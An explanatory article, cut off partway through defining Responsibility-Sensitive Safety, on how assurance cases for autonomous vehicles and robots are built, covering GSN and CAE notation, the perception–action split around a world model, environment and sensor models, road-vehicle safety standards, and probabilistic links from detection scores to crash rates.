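# Assurance cases for autonomous vehicles and robots: how environment models and sensor models support a safety argument

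## What an assurance case is and what autonomy adds

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as intended in a stated use and environment. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), centers its definition on "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence". When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

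Claims are true-or-false statements about the system and its surroundings. Evidence is the record of tests, analyses, proofs and past operation, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. For example, the developer of a low-speed driverless shuttle on a university campus might claim that it will stop in time when a pedestrian steps into its path. The evidence might consist of brake tests and recordings in which the perception software detected pedestrians. The argument must explain why these results together mean that the shuttle will stop on that route, in the weather it encounters, for the people who walk there. Parts of the argument may have no support, such as a claim that nobody on the campus runs into the road faster than a certain speed. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) call a claim asserted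 as true without justification an assumption.

An assurance case differs from ordinary compliance with a standard mainly in its explicit argument, as Rushby (2015) observed in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. A conventional standard essentially lists the evidence a developer must produce, without stating why that evidence should be enough. Where designs change slowly, a long service record can show that it is. Automated vehicles have no comparable record, so developers have to write down their reasons for others to challenge.

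For road vehicles, "safe" means free of unreasonable risk, not free of all risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the argument has to start from residual risk, which is what remains after all safety measures and what society is prepared to accept. The safety claim applies only within the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and other road users for which engineers designed the system. The shuttle's ODD might be one marked route, below 20 km/h, in daylight and without snow. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) includes the ODD in the top claim of its template, which is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate there. The shuttle's case would not cover a snowy evening, except for whatever it has to establish about how the shuttle behaves when snow starts to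 fall.

Safety cases developed in high-hazard industries. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the structured safety case to the 1970s, when developers first had to provide an argument for how a system's design and the checks on it combined to ensure safety. According to Wagner and Carlan, by 1989 British rules on major industrial accidents required chemical sites to write a report called a "safety case". Computer control then made plants harder to describe in plain prose, and in the early 1990s researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. In the same period, Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). Both notations are still in use.

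### Writing the argument down

A GSN diagram has six principal elements. The examples in the table paraphrase SCSC's own.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X tolerates the failure of any single component |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to its supporting goals | Argue by eliminating every hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A pointer to an item of evidence | The fault tree for hazard H1 |
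| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | The list of identified hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | The team has identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a goal to the strategies, sub-goals or solutions beneath it. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of" and runs to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, because a goal in a loop would support itself.

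In GSN, a justification applies only to the element it touches, but an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it enters. If the shuttle's developers attach "pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second" near the top of the diagram, every claim below depends on that condition, including claims in branches written by people who had not considered running children. The diagram does not make the assumption true. SCSC states explicitly that GSN documents an asserted argument and does not establish it.

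CAE expresses much the same content as GSN with fewer shapes. A GSN goal corresponds to a CAE claim, and a GSN strategy to a CAE argument. CAE also has five standard argument steps, called "blocks", which come from a study of real safety cases. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "stops safely" becomes "stops at least one metre short". Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution applies a claim about one object to an equivalent object, for example from the shuttle on the test track to others of the same build. Calculation derives a value, and evidence incorporation links a claim directly to a result.

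### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if true sub-claims guarantee that the claim above them is true, and inductive if they only make it probable or credible. Wagner and Carlan note that most steps in safety cases are inductive.

Suppose the shuttle's developers list its hazards, show that they have dealt with each one, and conclude that the shuttle is safe. This step is inductive because the list may have gaps. It becomes deductive once they add two side claims, that the list is complete and that dealing with the hazards one at a time deals with them all together. The second claim is easy to overlook, but it can be false. For example, hard braking removes a hazard to the pedestrian but creates one for a standing passenger.

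Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps of an argument to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", because an inductive step leaves its doubts spread through the reasoning, while a side claim states the doubt in one place, where a reviewer can ask for evidence. For work in progress they suggest an unsupported placeholder, in effect "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets a looser test, under which a case is logically sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps meet a threshold of credibility fixed in advance. For a vehicle on open roads, the difference may be smaller than it looks. The stricter form makes uncertainty easier to see but does not reduce it, since a side claim that the hazard list is complete will itself rest on judgement.

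Where evidence meets a claim, deduction gives out in any case and somebody has to weigh the evidence. The obvious measure is P(c | e), the probability of the claim c given the evidence e. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this number can be high although the evidence contributes almost nothing, and they prefer to ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its negation. One measure that does this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

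(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

The measure is near zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's detector reliably finds pedestrians, and the evidence is a good score on recordings from last year's camera. Reviewers who already put the claim at 90 per cent might judge such a score 90 per cent likely if the claim is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false, since the old camera reveals little about the new one. The probability of the claim then rises to 91 per cent, which looks reassuring, but the measure is only 0.06. If the recordings came from the new camera on the actual route, and a good score were only 10 per cent likely if the claim is false, the measure would be 0.8. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise reviewers to use "low", "medium" and "high" instead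 of numbers.

The camera example also illustrates a defeater, which is a stated reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, as the change of camera does here. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a test in which the shuttle failed to detect someone. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as methodically as they search for hazards, and to record in the case how they answered each one. They see this partly as a guard against confirmation bias, a natural danger when the people writing the case want the system approved.

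### The control loop

Whether the shuttle stops depends on a cycle that repeats many times a second. Write x for the true state that matters for the claim, here the shuttle's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Write w for everything else in the surroundings that has an influence: light, rain, the grip of the road, the pedestrian's next step. At each moment t:

- yₜ = g(xₜ, wₜ). The sensor g turns the true state and surroundings into a reading y, such as a camera image.
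- x̂ₜ = h(yₜ). Perception h turns the reading into an estimate x̂ of the state.
- uₜ = π(x̂ₜ). The policy π chooses an action u, such as braking, from the estimate.
- xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ). The dynamics f give the next true state.

The policy never has access to x. If perception places the pedestrian further away than he is, the shuttle brakes late, and at the next reading it is closer than it should be, with less road left to correct the mistake. But a nearer pedestrian fills more of the image and may be easier to locate, so the error may shrink as the danger grows. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because each step affects the next reading. A detection score on a fixed set of recordings therefore cannot show whether the shuttle stops, because the shuttle's behaviour does not change the next image in a recording.

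The formula for h is a simplification, because perception software usually carries information forward from earlier readings. John Rushby, on his research page at the research institute SRI, describes a lane detector that starts with its best guess from previous frames and uses each new frame to correct it. This helps it keep track of the lane through a stretch of scuffed markings. In such a system, the input to h is the recent history of readings.

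### Four models with similar names

Arguments about this loop refer to several "models", and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge what a piece of evidence supports.

| Term | Who or what produces it | What it describes | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Engineers, in advance | What the surroundings may contain and do (the possible w, and its effect on x) | People may step out from behind a parked van, at up to 3 metres per second |
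| World model | The vehicle's software, moment by moment | The vehicle's current picture of its surroundings (x̂) | A person, nine metres ahead, moving left |
| Sensor model | Engineers, from physics and measurement | The reading for a given true situation (g) | How heavy rain weakens the laser echo from a dark coat |
| Perception error model | Engineers, from test data | How the estimate differs from the truth (x̂ against x, through g and h together) | How often distance is wrong by more than half a metre, and how often the person is missing altogether |

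The environment model and the world model fail in different ways. Leaving skateboarders out of the environment model is an error in a document, and it affects every shuttle every day. If the world model lacks a skateboarder who is in the road, one shuttle has made an error at one moment, which the engineers may have foreseen and allowed for. The ODD sets the boundary within which the shuttle may operate, and the environment model describes what can happen inside it.

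A sensor model simulates only the sensor's readings, which engineers can feed to the real perception software to see what it outputs. A perception error model also covers the software, so engineers can leave the software out of a simulation and add errors directly to the true state. This is quicker, but it is only as good as the data on past errors.

On the SRI page, Rushby proposes a test of perception software. Engineers generate scenarios from a modelled world, run the software on them, and compare the world model it builds with the original. They then degrade the scenarios, for example by obscuring the lane markings, until the two models diverge. More usual tests run the complete vehicle and count hazardous outcomes, and Rushby argues that these confound errors in the world model with errors in the vehicle's actions. He calls the proposal as a whole highly speculative, but distinguishing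 the two kinds of error is useful regardless.

### What autonomy changes

In an ordinary car, the driver performs the functions of h and π and also copes with situations that no designer considered, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A safety case for the brakes can assume that such a driver is present. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard known as UL 4600, assumes instead that the vehicle drives without human supervision and without any expectation that a human will step in. The vehicle itself must therefore handle the situations its designers did not consider.

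Designers will leave things out. Loba and colleagues use the term "open context" for surroundings that nobody can fully specify at design time because they are too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. They argue that gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests. Rushby has heard, second-hand, of one set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half took 5,287. If that pattern holds, a team can make fast progress on common situations and still have most of its list left to cover.

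Perfect software does not help if its requirements are wrong. Rushby gives the example of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, writing while investigators were still at work. A flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor, and the pilots could not work out what was happening. As far as anyone knew, the software did exactly what its requirements specified. The designers had trusted a single g in the loop. Aircraft at least carry pilots who may be able to recover from such a failure, although the pilots in these crashes could not.

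Learned perception adds a different kind of difficulty. Engineers can specify the distance within which a brake must stop the vehicle from a given speed on a given surface, but no one can write an equally complete rule for which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues looked at attempts to prove properties of such networks. Much of that research concerns pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input leave the network's answer unchanged. They doubt that this research supports much confidence, because nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the answer should be stable, the mathematical measure of a "small" change poorly matches what people see, and an attacker can simply cover a stop sign. They also found ordinary programming errors in the code around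 a widely used open-source vision network, including unchecked operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights.

In a later report from the same project, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) say that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for safety, but they are more optimistic about planning software. If they are right, an assurance case has to describe how h errs and show that the rest of the loop can tolerate those errors, because it cannot rely on a proof that h is correct.

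The case also has to remain valid after deployment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues say its minimum contents include whether the system is trustworthy enough to deploy at first and whether it will stay so as surroundings, threats and failures change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), from TU Braunschweig, holds that operation in open contexts inevitably involves incidents, and proposes that developers build the argument alongside the vehicle from the earliest stages and maintain it afterwards. This gives engineers a better chance of catching assumptions they would not remember making if they assembled the argument at the end, while the design is still easy to change.

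### Standards that ask for a case or shape it

Some laws now require a safety case, and five standards documents govern much of what goes into one for road vehicles. Several of these documents refer to levels of automation. At level 3, the system drives but a person must take over on request. At level 4, it needs no such person within its ODD, and at level 5 it has no ODD limits. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two older ISO standards, 26262 and 21448, as insufficient for levels 3 to 5, and the newer documents as complements to them.

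- UL 4600 sets criteria for judging the safety case of a vehicle that drives itself unsupervised, and its current edition is the third, which added trucks in March 2023 according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).
- ISO 26262, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and calls for a safety case compiled from the products of the safety life cycle; the 2018 edition is current, and a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor to its Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026.
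- ISO 21448, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides a general argument framework for hazards that arise with nothing broken, because a specification or a component's performance falls short; the first edition is current, and ISO began study of a working draft for its successor in July 2026.
- ISO/TS 5083, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), now in its first edition, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety at levels 3 and 4, from design through to activities after deployment.
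- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and devotes a full clause to assurance arguments for them; it too is in its first edition, which ISO has already marked for revision.

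## How the safety argument is divided between perception and action

The claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians is too broad to test directly, so the developers have to split it into claims they can support separately. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) splits the argument at the world model, which is the vehicle's representation of its surroundings. One part of the argument has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and the other that the vehicle's actions are safe, given that model. In the control loop, the first part covers the sensor g and perception h, and the second covers the policy π and the dynamics f.

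Perception and action need different evidence. Machine learning may produce the plan, but conventional software can check it. Once the shuttle has a position and speed for everyone nearby, checking that it can stop in time is mostly arithmetic, and engineers have long experience of assuring such software. The check could enforce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Perception is harder to assure because developers have no complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues regard learned image recognition as very sophisticated curve fitting and call it "reckless" to assume that its performance is robust. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the claim about the world model, which is why they call their approach model-centred assurance.

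### How accurate the world model has to be

The world model does not have to be exact. Jha and colleagues require it to be "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the model must also be safe in the world. Writing x for the true state, x̂ for the world model and u for an action, the condition is

safe(u, x̂) ⇒ safe(u, x), for every action u that the vehicle might choose.

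Any action that looks safe in the world model must be safe in reality, but an action that is safe in reality need not look safe in the model. If the model places a pedestrian eight metres ahead when he is nine metres ahead, the shuttle brakes a little early and loses some time. If the model places him ten metres ahead, driving on for one more metre may look safe when it is not, which violates the condition.

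A model with extra objects in it can still lead to unsafe actions. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, describe an emergency braking system that responds to an obstacle that is not there, causing the car behind to hit the braking vehicle. Hard braking was the safest choice according to the model, but driving on would have been safer. Jha and colleagues treat each action as either safe or unsafe, which hides this kind of trade-off. The shuttle's developers would have to check the condition for each hazard, including the hazard to a standing passenger.

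To keep the model accurate, Jha and colleagues propose reversing the usual direction of perception, so that the vehicle uses its current model of the world to predict what its detectors should report next, rather than only building the model from sensor readings. The difference between the prediction and the report is the prediction error. A small error leads to a small update, while a large one is a "surprise" that can come from a faulty sensor, a wrong model or a real event such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

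The perception part of the argument has two branches. The first must show that small prediction errors mean the model is safely approximate. The main threat to this branch is a consistent blind spot. A system that cannot detect red cars builds a model without them and predicts that it will see none, so its prediction errors stay small until it collides with one. Jha and colleagues would look for such faults with the simulation test that Rushby also describes on his SRI page. They think a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance, because the test is meant to find consistent faults rather than very rare events.

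The second branch must show that the vehicle responds safely to large errors. For a brief misreading, it can extrapolate from the last few frames or rely on a different kind of sensor. For anything longer, a slower reasoning component repairs the model. This component can also add "ghosts", such as a possible vehicle hidden behind a truck, so that the planner leaves room for one. Jha and colleagues argue that such reasoning only makes the model more conservative, which is true of ghosts but less clear in another of their examples. A detector reports a bicycle on a freeway, and the component concludes that it must be a picture on the back of a van, since bicycles are not allowed there. This inference removes a cyclist from the model, and in some cases the cyclist may be real. The proposal is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study, so it gives no basis for estimating how often such a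 mistake would occur.

### From a proof about a model to a claim about the road

Both parts of the argument also depend on models that engineers write in advance. A proof that the shuttle brakes in time is a proof about equations for the brakes, the road and the pedestrian. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formula for carrying such a result over to the real vehicle. Let m be the engineers' model, d the data and other materials they used in design, s the real system, and e the conditions it meets in operation. Then

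(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ ((s, e, m, d) ⊨ A) ⇒ (s, e ⊨ G).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is the guarantee that engineers have proved about the model, A is the set of assumptions, and G is the matching guarantee about the real system. For the shuttle, Ĝ might be that the modelled shuttle always stops at least one metre short of a pedestrian. A would include that real pedestrians move no faster than modelled ones, that the real brakes are at least as strong as in the model, and that perception errors stay within the limits used in the proof. If all the assumptions are true, the real shuttle also stops at least one metre short. If one is false, the shuttle may still stop in time, but the proof is no longer a reason to think it will.

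The formula shows where doubt remains after a proof. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out false, which excludes statements like "the environment behaves reasonably". An assumption can also connect all four ingredients. A common example is that readings in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the design data, which a new camera or a first winter can easily make false.

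Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under software control. The papers came from control theory, formal verification and runtime assurance, and contained 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The team labelled each assumption with one or more tags, 637 in all. Modelling accounted for 53.8 per cent of the tags, external constraints for 19.0 per cent, physical conditions for 18.7 per cent, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5 per cent. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the conditions for safety than of those for feasibility or performance.

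These figures describe only what authors write down, and they probably exaggerate the gap. Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted some sensing assumptions under their broadest tag, which covers the choice of mathematical abstraction, and that their selection of papers under-represents work on perception. Even so, developers who use a theorem from this literature should expect to supply some of the sensing assumptions themselves. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and Ozay as a good model. It guarantees safety if no more than a stated number of measurements are missing from any consecutive series of a fixed length, a condition engineers can check against a log file.

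### The shuttle's argument tree

With the split at the world model, the shuttle's argument might look like this:

- Claim 1: On its marked route, the shuttle stops at least one metre short of any pedestrian who enters its path.
  - Context: the ODD, and the environment model, which lists who uses the route and how they may move.
  - Assumption: nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second.
  - Strategy: argue separately about the world model and about the shuttle's actions.
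  - Claim 2 (perception): The world model contains every pedestrian who could reach the path in time to be in danger, or marks the place where one could be hidden, and never puts a pedestrian more than half a metre too far away.
    - Solutions: detection results on recordings from the route, measured distance errors, and tests of the laser sensor in rain.
  - Claim 3 (action): If the world model is that accurate, the shuttle brakes early enough.
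    - Assumption: the grip of the road never falls below the value in the braking calculation.
    - Solutions: the braking calculation, brake tests, and tests that feed artificial world models to the planner.
  - Claim 4 (side claim): Claims 2 and 3 together are enough for claim 1.
    - Solution: a review showing that both teams used the same error limits and the same pedestrian speeds.

The environment model is in the context and assumption nodes, and the sensor evidence is in the solutions under claim 2. In an example with invented numbers, the shuttle travels at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second. It covers 2 metres during its 0.4-second reaction time and another 5 metres while braking at 2.5 m/s². Clearance adds 1 metre and perception error adds 0.5 metres, so the shuttle must begin to react when the world model shows a pedestrian 8.5 metres ahead. Suppose heavy rain increases the distance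 error to 2 metres. The pedestrian is then only 6.5 metres away when the shuttle begins to react, and the shuttle hits him because it needs 7 metres to stop. The braking calculation was correct, but claim 2 was false in heavy rain, and its evidence, collected on dry days, did not reveal this.

Other mistakes would make other claims fail.

| What is wrong | Where it is in the tree | Claim that fails | Result |
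|---|---|---|---|
| Some people run at 5 metres per second | Assumption, from the environment model | Claim 3 | The shuttle detects a runner correctly but does not allow for his reaching the path in time |
| The environment model omits skateboarders | Context | Claims 2 and 3 | The detector may miss a skateboarder, and the planner has no suitable speed for one |
| The detection tests included nobody in dark clothing | Solution, from sensor evidence | Claim 2 | The shuttle drives towards a person it has not detected |
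| Wet leaves make the road more slippery than the calculation allows | Assumption, from the environment model | Claim 3 | The shuttle brakes on time but slides too far |
| The planning team allowed for half a metre of error and the perception team for one metre | Side claim | Claim 4 | The shuttle stops too close or too late, although each team met its own target |

The last mistake is easy to make because no single team is responsible for it. The first two are easy to miss because, in GSN, contexts and assumptions have no evidence beneath them. A reviewer who follows the claims down to their evidence will find the detection tests, but nobody has to show that the environment model is right unless the developers add a separate argument for it.

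### Giving the environment model its own argument

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, sets out eight stages of work, each with an argument pattern that developers can fill in. The first stage produces a set of operating scenarios and an Operational Domain Model, a general term for what the car industry calls the operational design domain (ODD). The main argument uses both as context for the claim that the system is safe. A marker on the context node points to a separate argument that the model includes every feature of the surroundings that could affect safety, each in enough detail. A validation report provides the evidence for this second argument.

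The right level of detail depends partly on the sensors. For an autonomous shuttle in a pedestrian area, SACE advises listing children and adults separately instead of "people". For an office robot, it advises recording what doors are made of, because a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent one. The material makes little difference to where the robot can drive, so an engineer thinking only about movement might leave it out. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. SACE acknowledges that nobody can list all the scenarios on an urban street, although its pattern includes the claim that developers have identified the relevant ones "completely and correctly". In practice, the evidence for that claim is expert review, simulation and comparison with field data, which will always leave some doubt.

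For each decision the system makes, the second stage of SACE compares the true situation with the system's "belief state", meaning what its world model contains. The first three rows below come from an example about a robot following a path, and the fourth comes from one about a car at a roundabout. The last column adds the division used by Jha and colleagues.

| True situation | World model | Action | Outcome | Part at fault |
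|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in path | Object in path | Continue | Collision | Action |
| Object in path | Path clear | Continue | Collision | Perception |
| Path clear | Path clear | Continue | Safe | Neither |
| No cyclist | Cyclist | Stop | Possible rear-end collision | Perception |

The first two rows end in the same collision, which is why Rushby objects to tests that count only hazardous outcomes.

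Molloy and McDermid, also at York, focus on failures of perception. They point out that the decision software has to treat the world model as "ground truth" because it has no other source to check the model against, so even a correct decision algorithm can act dangerously. They call a significant mismatch between the world model and reality a hazardous internal system state. To find such states in advance, they adapt HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply a list of prompts to each flow in a plant. Their version has ten prompts for perception, including "not" for a missed object, "as well as" for an object that is not there, "late", and "other than" for a wrong label, as when a Tesla misclassified the moon as an amber traffic light. They add "intermittent" to the traditional list, for objects that appear and disappear between frames or keep changing label, as happened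 before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The shuttle's claim 2 needs their method, even though it produces safety requirements rather than an argument. "No more than half a metre too far away" covers only one type of error. Working through the prompts would reveal others, such as the world model showing a pedestrian walking in the wrong direction. It would also identify errors that do not matter. In one of their pictures, a detector misses several people at a crossing but finds the one in most danger, and the vehicle's behaviour is arguably still safe.

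### From detection scores to crashes

Requirements of this kind still do not show how a test score supports a safety claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer CAE templates for autonomous systems, with separate ones for a learned sensor and for the monitors that guard it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that these templates include an example of a system-level claim, at most 89 crashes per million miles, and an example of a component claim, that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images. They note that the templates do not show how the second claim affects the first.

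Salay and colleagues fill the gap with a template in which every claim above the test results is a limit on a probability. They start from a driving scenario and the sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The probability of a crash of this type is then

P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and errors).

They add up the results for all such types, plus a remainder for those that nobody has identified.

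In the worked example, a car with a laser-based detector that processes ten frames a second approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Calculations from physics and simulation show that a gap in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough to cause a crash if it comes at the worst moment. The tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames.

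They then tested the detector on KITTI, a public collection of recordings made around Karlsruhe. It missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded frames. Allowing for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence raises these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. At these higher rates, if misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in one approach is at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives an overall bound of about 1 in 10,000.

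Salay and colleagues assume that such an approach happens at every intersection, once every 500 metres, and that 14 misses always cause a crash. Together these figures give a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or roughly one crash every 5,000 kilometres. That rate would be too high to release a car, but it is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast. Although the detector missed fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes account for almost 90 per cent of the limit, because there were only 67 crowded frames and the allowance for sampling error is therefore large. The developers could lower the limit considerably by recording more crowded scenes, without changing the detector. They could not have learned this from an overall detection score.

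The calculation is weakest in assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every frame. Suppose that for one stopped car in a thousand (an invented figure), the detector misses the car in every frame. The probability of 14 misses is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. A low average miss rate does not rule out this problem, which is the same as that of the system that cannot detect red cars. The example also covers only one type of crash, gives no figure for the remainder, and assumes that every other component works.

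Salay and colleagues also treat the environment differently from SACE. Their template includes claims about the frequency of stopped cars and the share of crowded scenes, each with its own evidence, alongside claims about the detector's miss rates. This makes errors in the environmental figures visible, but it works only for features of the environment that someone can count.

### Driving systems with no separate world model

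All of these patterns require a world model that can be examined. An end-to-end driving system is one learned network that turns sensor readings directly into driving decisions, so h and π are no longer separate. The network's internal numbers encode something about the surroundings, but they need not include a list of pedestrians and their positions. Jha and colleagues anticipated this problem. They insist that the world model be "naturalistic", meaning that it represents pedestrians fairly directly, because safety requirements are in everyday terms, such as not hitting a pedestrian. If the shuttle used an end-to-end network, its developers could not test claim 2, and claim 3 would depend on a world model that they could not identify.

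Developers of end-to-end systems could still test the whole vehicle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for such systems consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed. It predicts that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms that monitor or constrain what the network proposes. Such a monitor needs a world model to evaluate proposals, which brings back the division between perception and action. If conventional software builds that model, it will probably be cruder than the network's perception and cause false alarms. If machine learning builds it, developers again have to assure a learned model.

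Another option is to put an explicit world model inside the network. *SafeDrive* (2026) does this with a "sparse" model that contains only the important road users and road features. It predicts their future states and uses the predictions to judge whether a planned path is safe. Engineers can test something like claim 2 by comparing those predictions with what the road users did. This comparison supports the safety argument only to the extent that the system's choice of path follows from the predictions, which the developers would have to show separately.

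Developers can also divide the argument by phase of development. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, does this in a case study of end-to-end driving, examining people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each phase. This approach does not need a world model. It can show that a team was careful at every step, but not which errors the finished network makes or whether the vehicle can tolerate them.

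Vision-language-action models make the problem harder because they also accept instructions in ordinary language. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RAISE, with two GSN patterns. One is for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They derive the claims from a hazard analysis of nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing, extended to cover the expected results of safe instructions. Their case study is SimLingo, a camera-based driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator.

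RAISE addresses the hazard of a passenger telling the car to do something dangerous, which the older patterns do not cover. It does not replace the missing world model, because whether "reverse" is a safe instruction depends on whether somebody is standing behind the car. Both patterns therefore rely on perception. The SimLingo case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, but Yu and colleagues develop only the goals about instructions and leave inconsistencies in perception to future work.

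The context nodes in the SimLingo case also limit what it can establish, because they restrict it to the CARLA simulator with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians wait for gaps, follow one another across the road and react to the car. In terms of Li and colleagues' formula, the case might support a guarantee about the simulator, but it would need further assumptions to support one about a street. SimLingo's written commentary on its driving cannot substitute for a world model either. The network produces both the commentary and the driving commands, but an accurate description of a pedestrian does not show that the command to brake depended on detecting one.

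## Environment models: what the argument assumes about the world

The randomly moving pedestrians in the SimLingo case are a crude environment model. Developers of a real shuttle have to describe real people, either loosely with a list of conditions or formally with inequalities, logic or probabilities. An exact description supports more conclusions than a loose one and is easier to disprove by observation.

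### Lists of conditions and scenarios

The loosest form of environment model is a taxonomy of the ODD. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts conditions under three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, fog and daylight; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. The shuttle's developers would mark each entry as inside or outside the ODD. For example, they might include light rain and cyclists but exclude snow. The completed list supports claims about scope. A reviewer can check that the tests included cyclists in light rain, and the developers can program the shuttle not to start in snow. But the list cannot support the claim that the shuttle brakes early enough, because it doesn't specify how sharply a cyclist may turn.

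A scenario catalogue adds events, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Engineers turn an event into a family of tests by giving ranges for walking speed and distance, and into a single test by choosing values. Passing the tests supports a claim about the listed scenarios. A claim about the whole route also needs a side claim that the catalogue is complete, as with the list of hazards. A team can tune a vehicle until it passes the listed scenarios but still fails in similar ones, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) compares to overfitting in machine learning.

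### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A bound is an assumed limit on what other road users do, such as that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Engineers can then prove a result for every situation within the bound, including situations that nobody listed. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye that can serve as a check on a planner.

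Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot protect itself if they swerve into it, and that banning such situations would amount to "staying in the parking lot". They therefore ask what a careful driver may reasonably assume about other people, an idea they take from the legal duty of care. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

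For the first rule, they consider two cars in a single lane and calculate the smallest safe gap:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − V²/(2B))

- d is the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the lead car.
- v is the speed of the following car, and V the speed of the lead car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the following car starts to brake.
- a is the hardest acceleration of the following car during that delay.
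- b is the least braking that the following car then applies.
- B is the hardest braking of the lead car.

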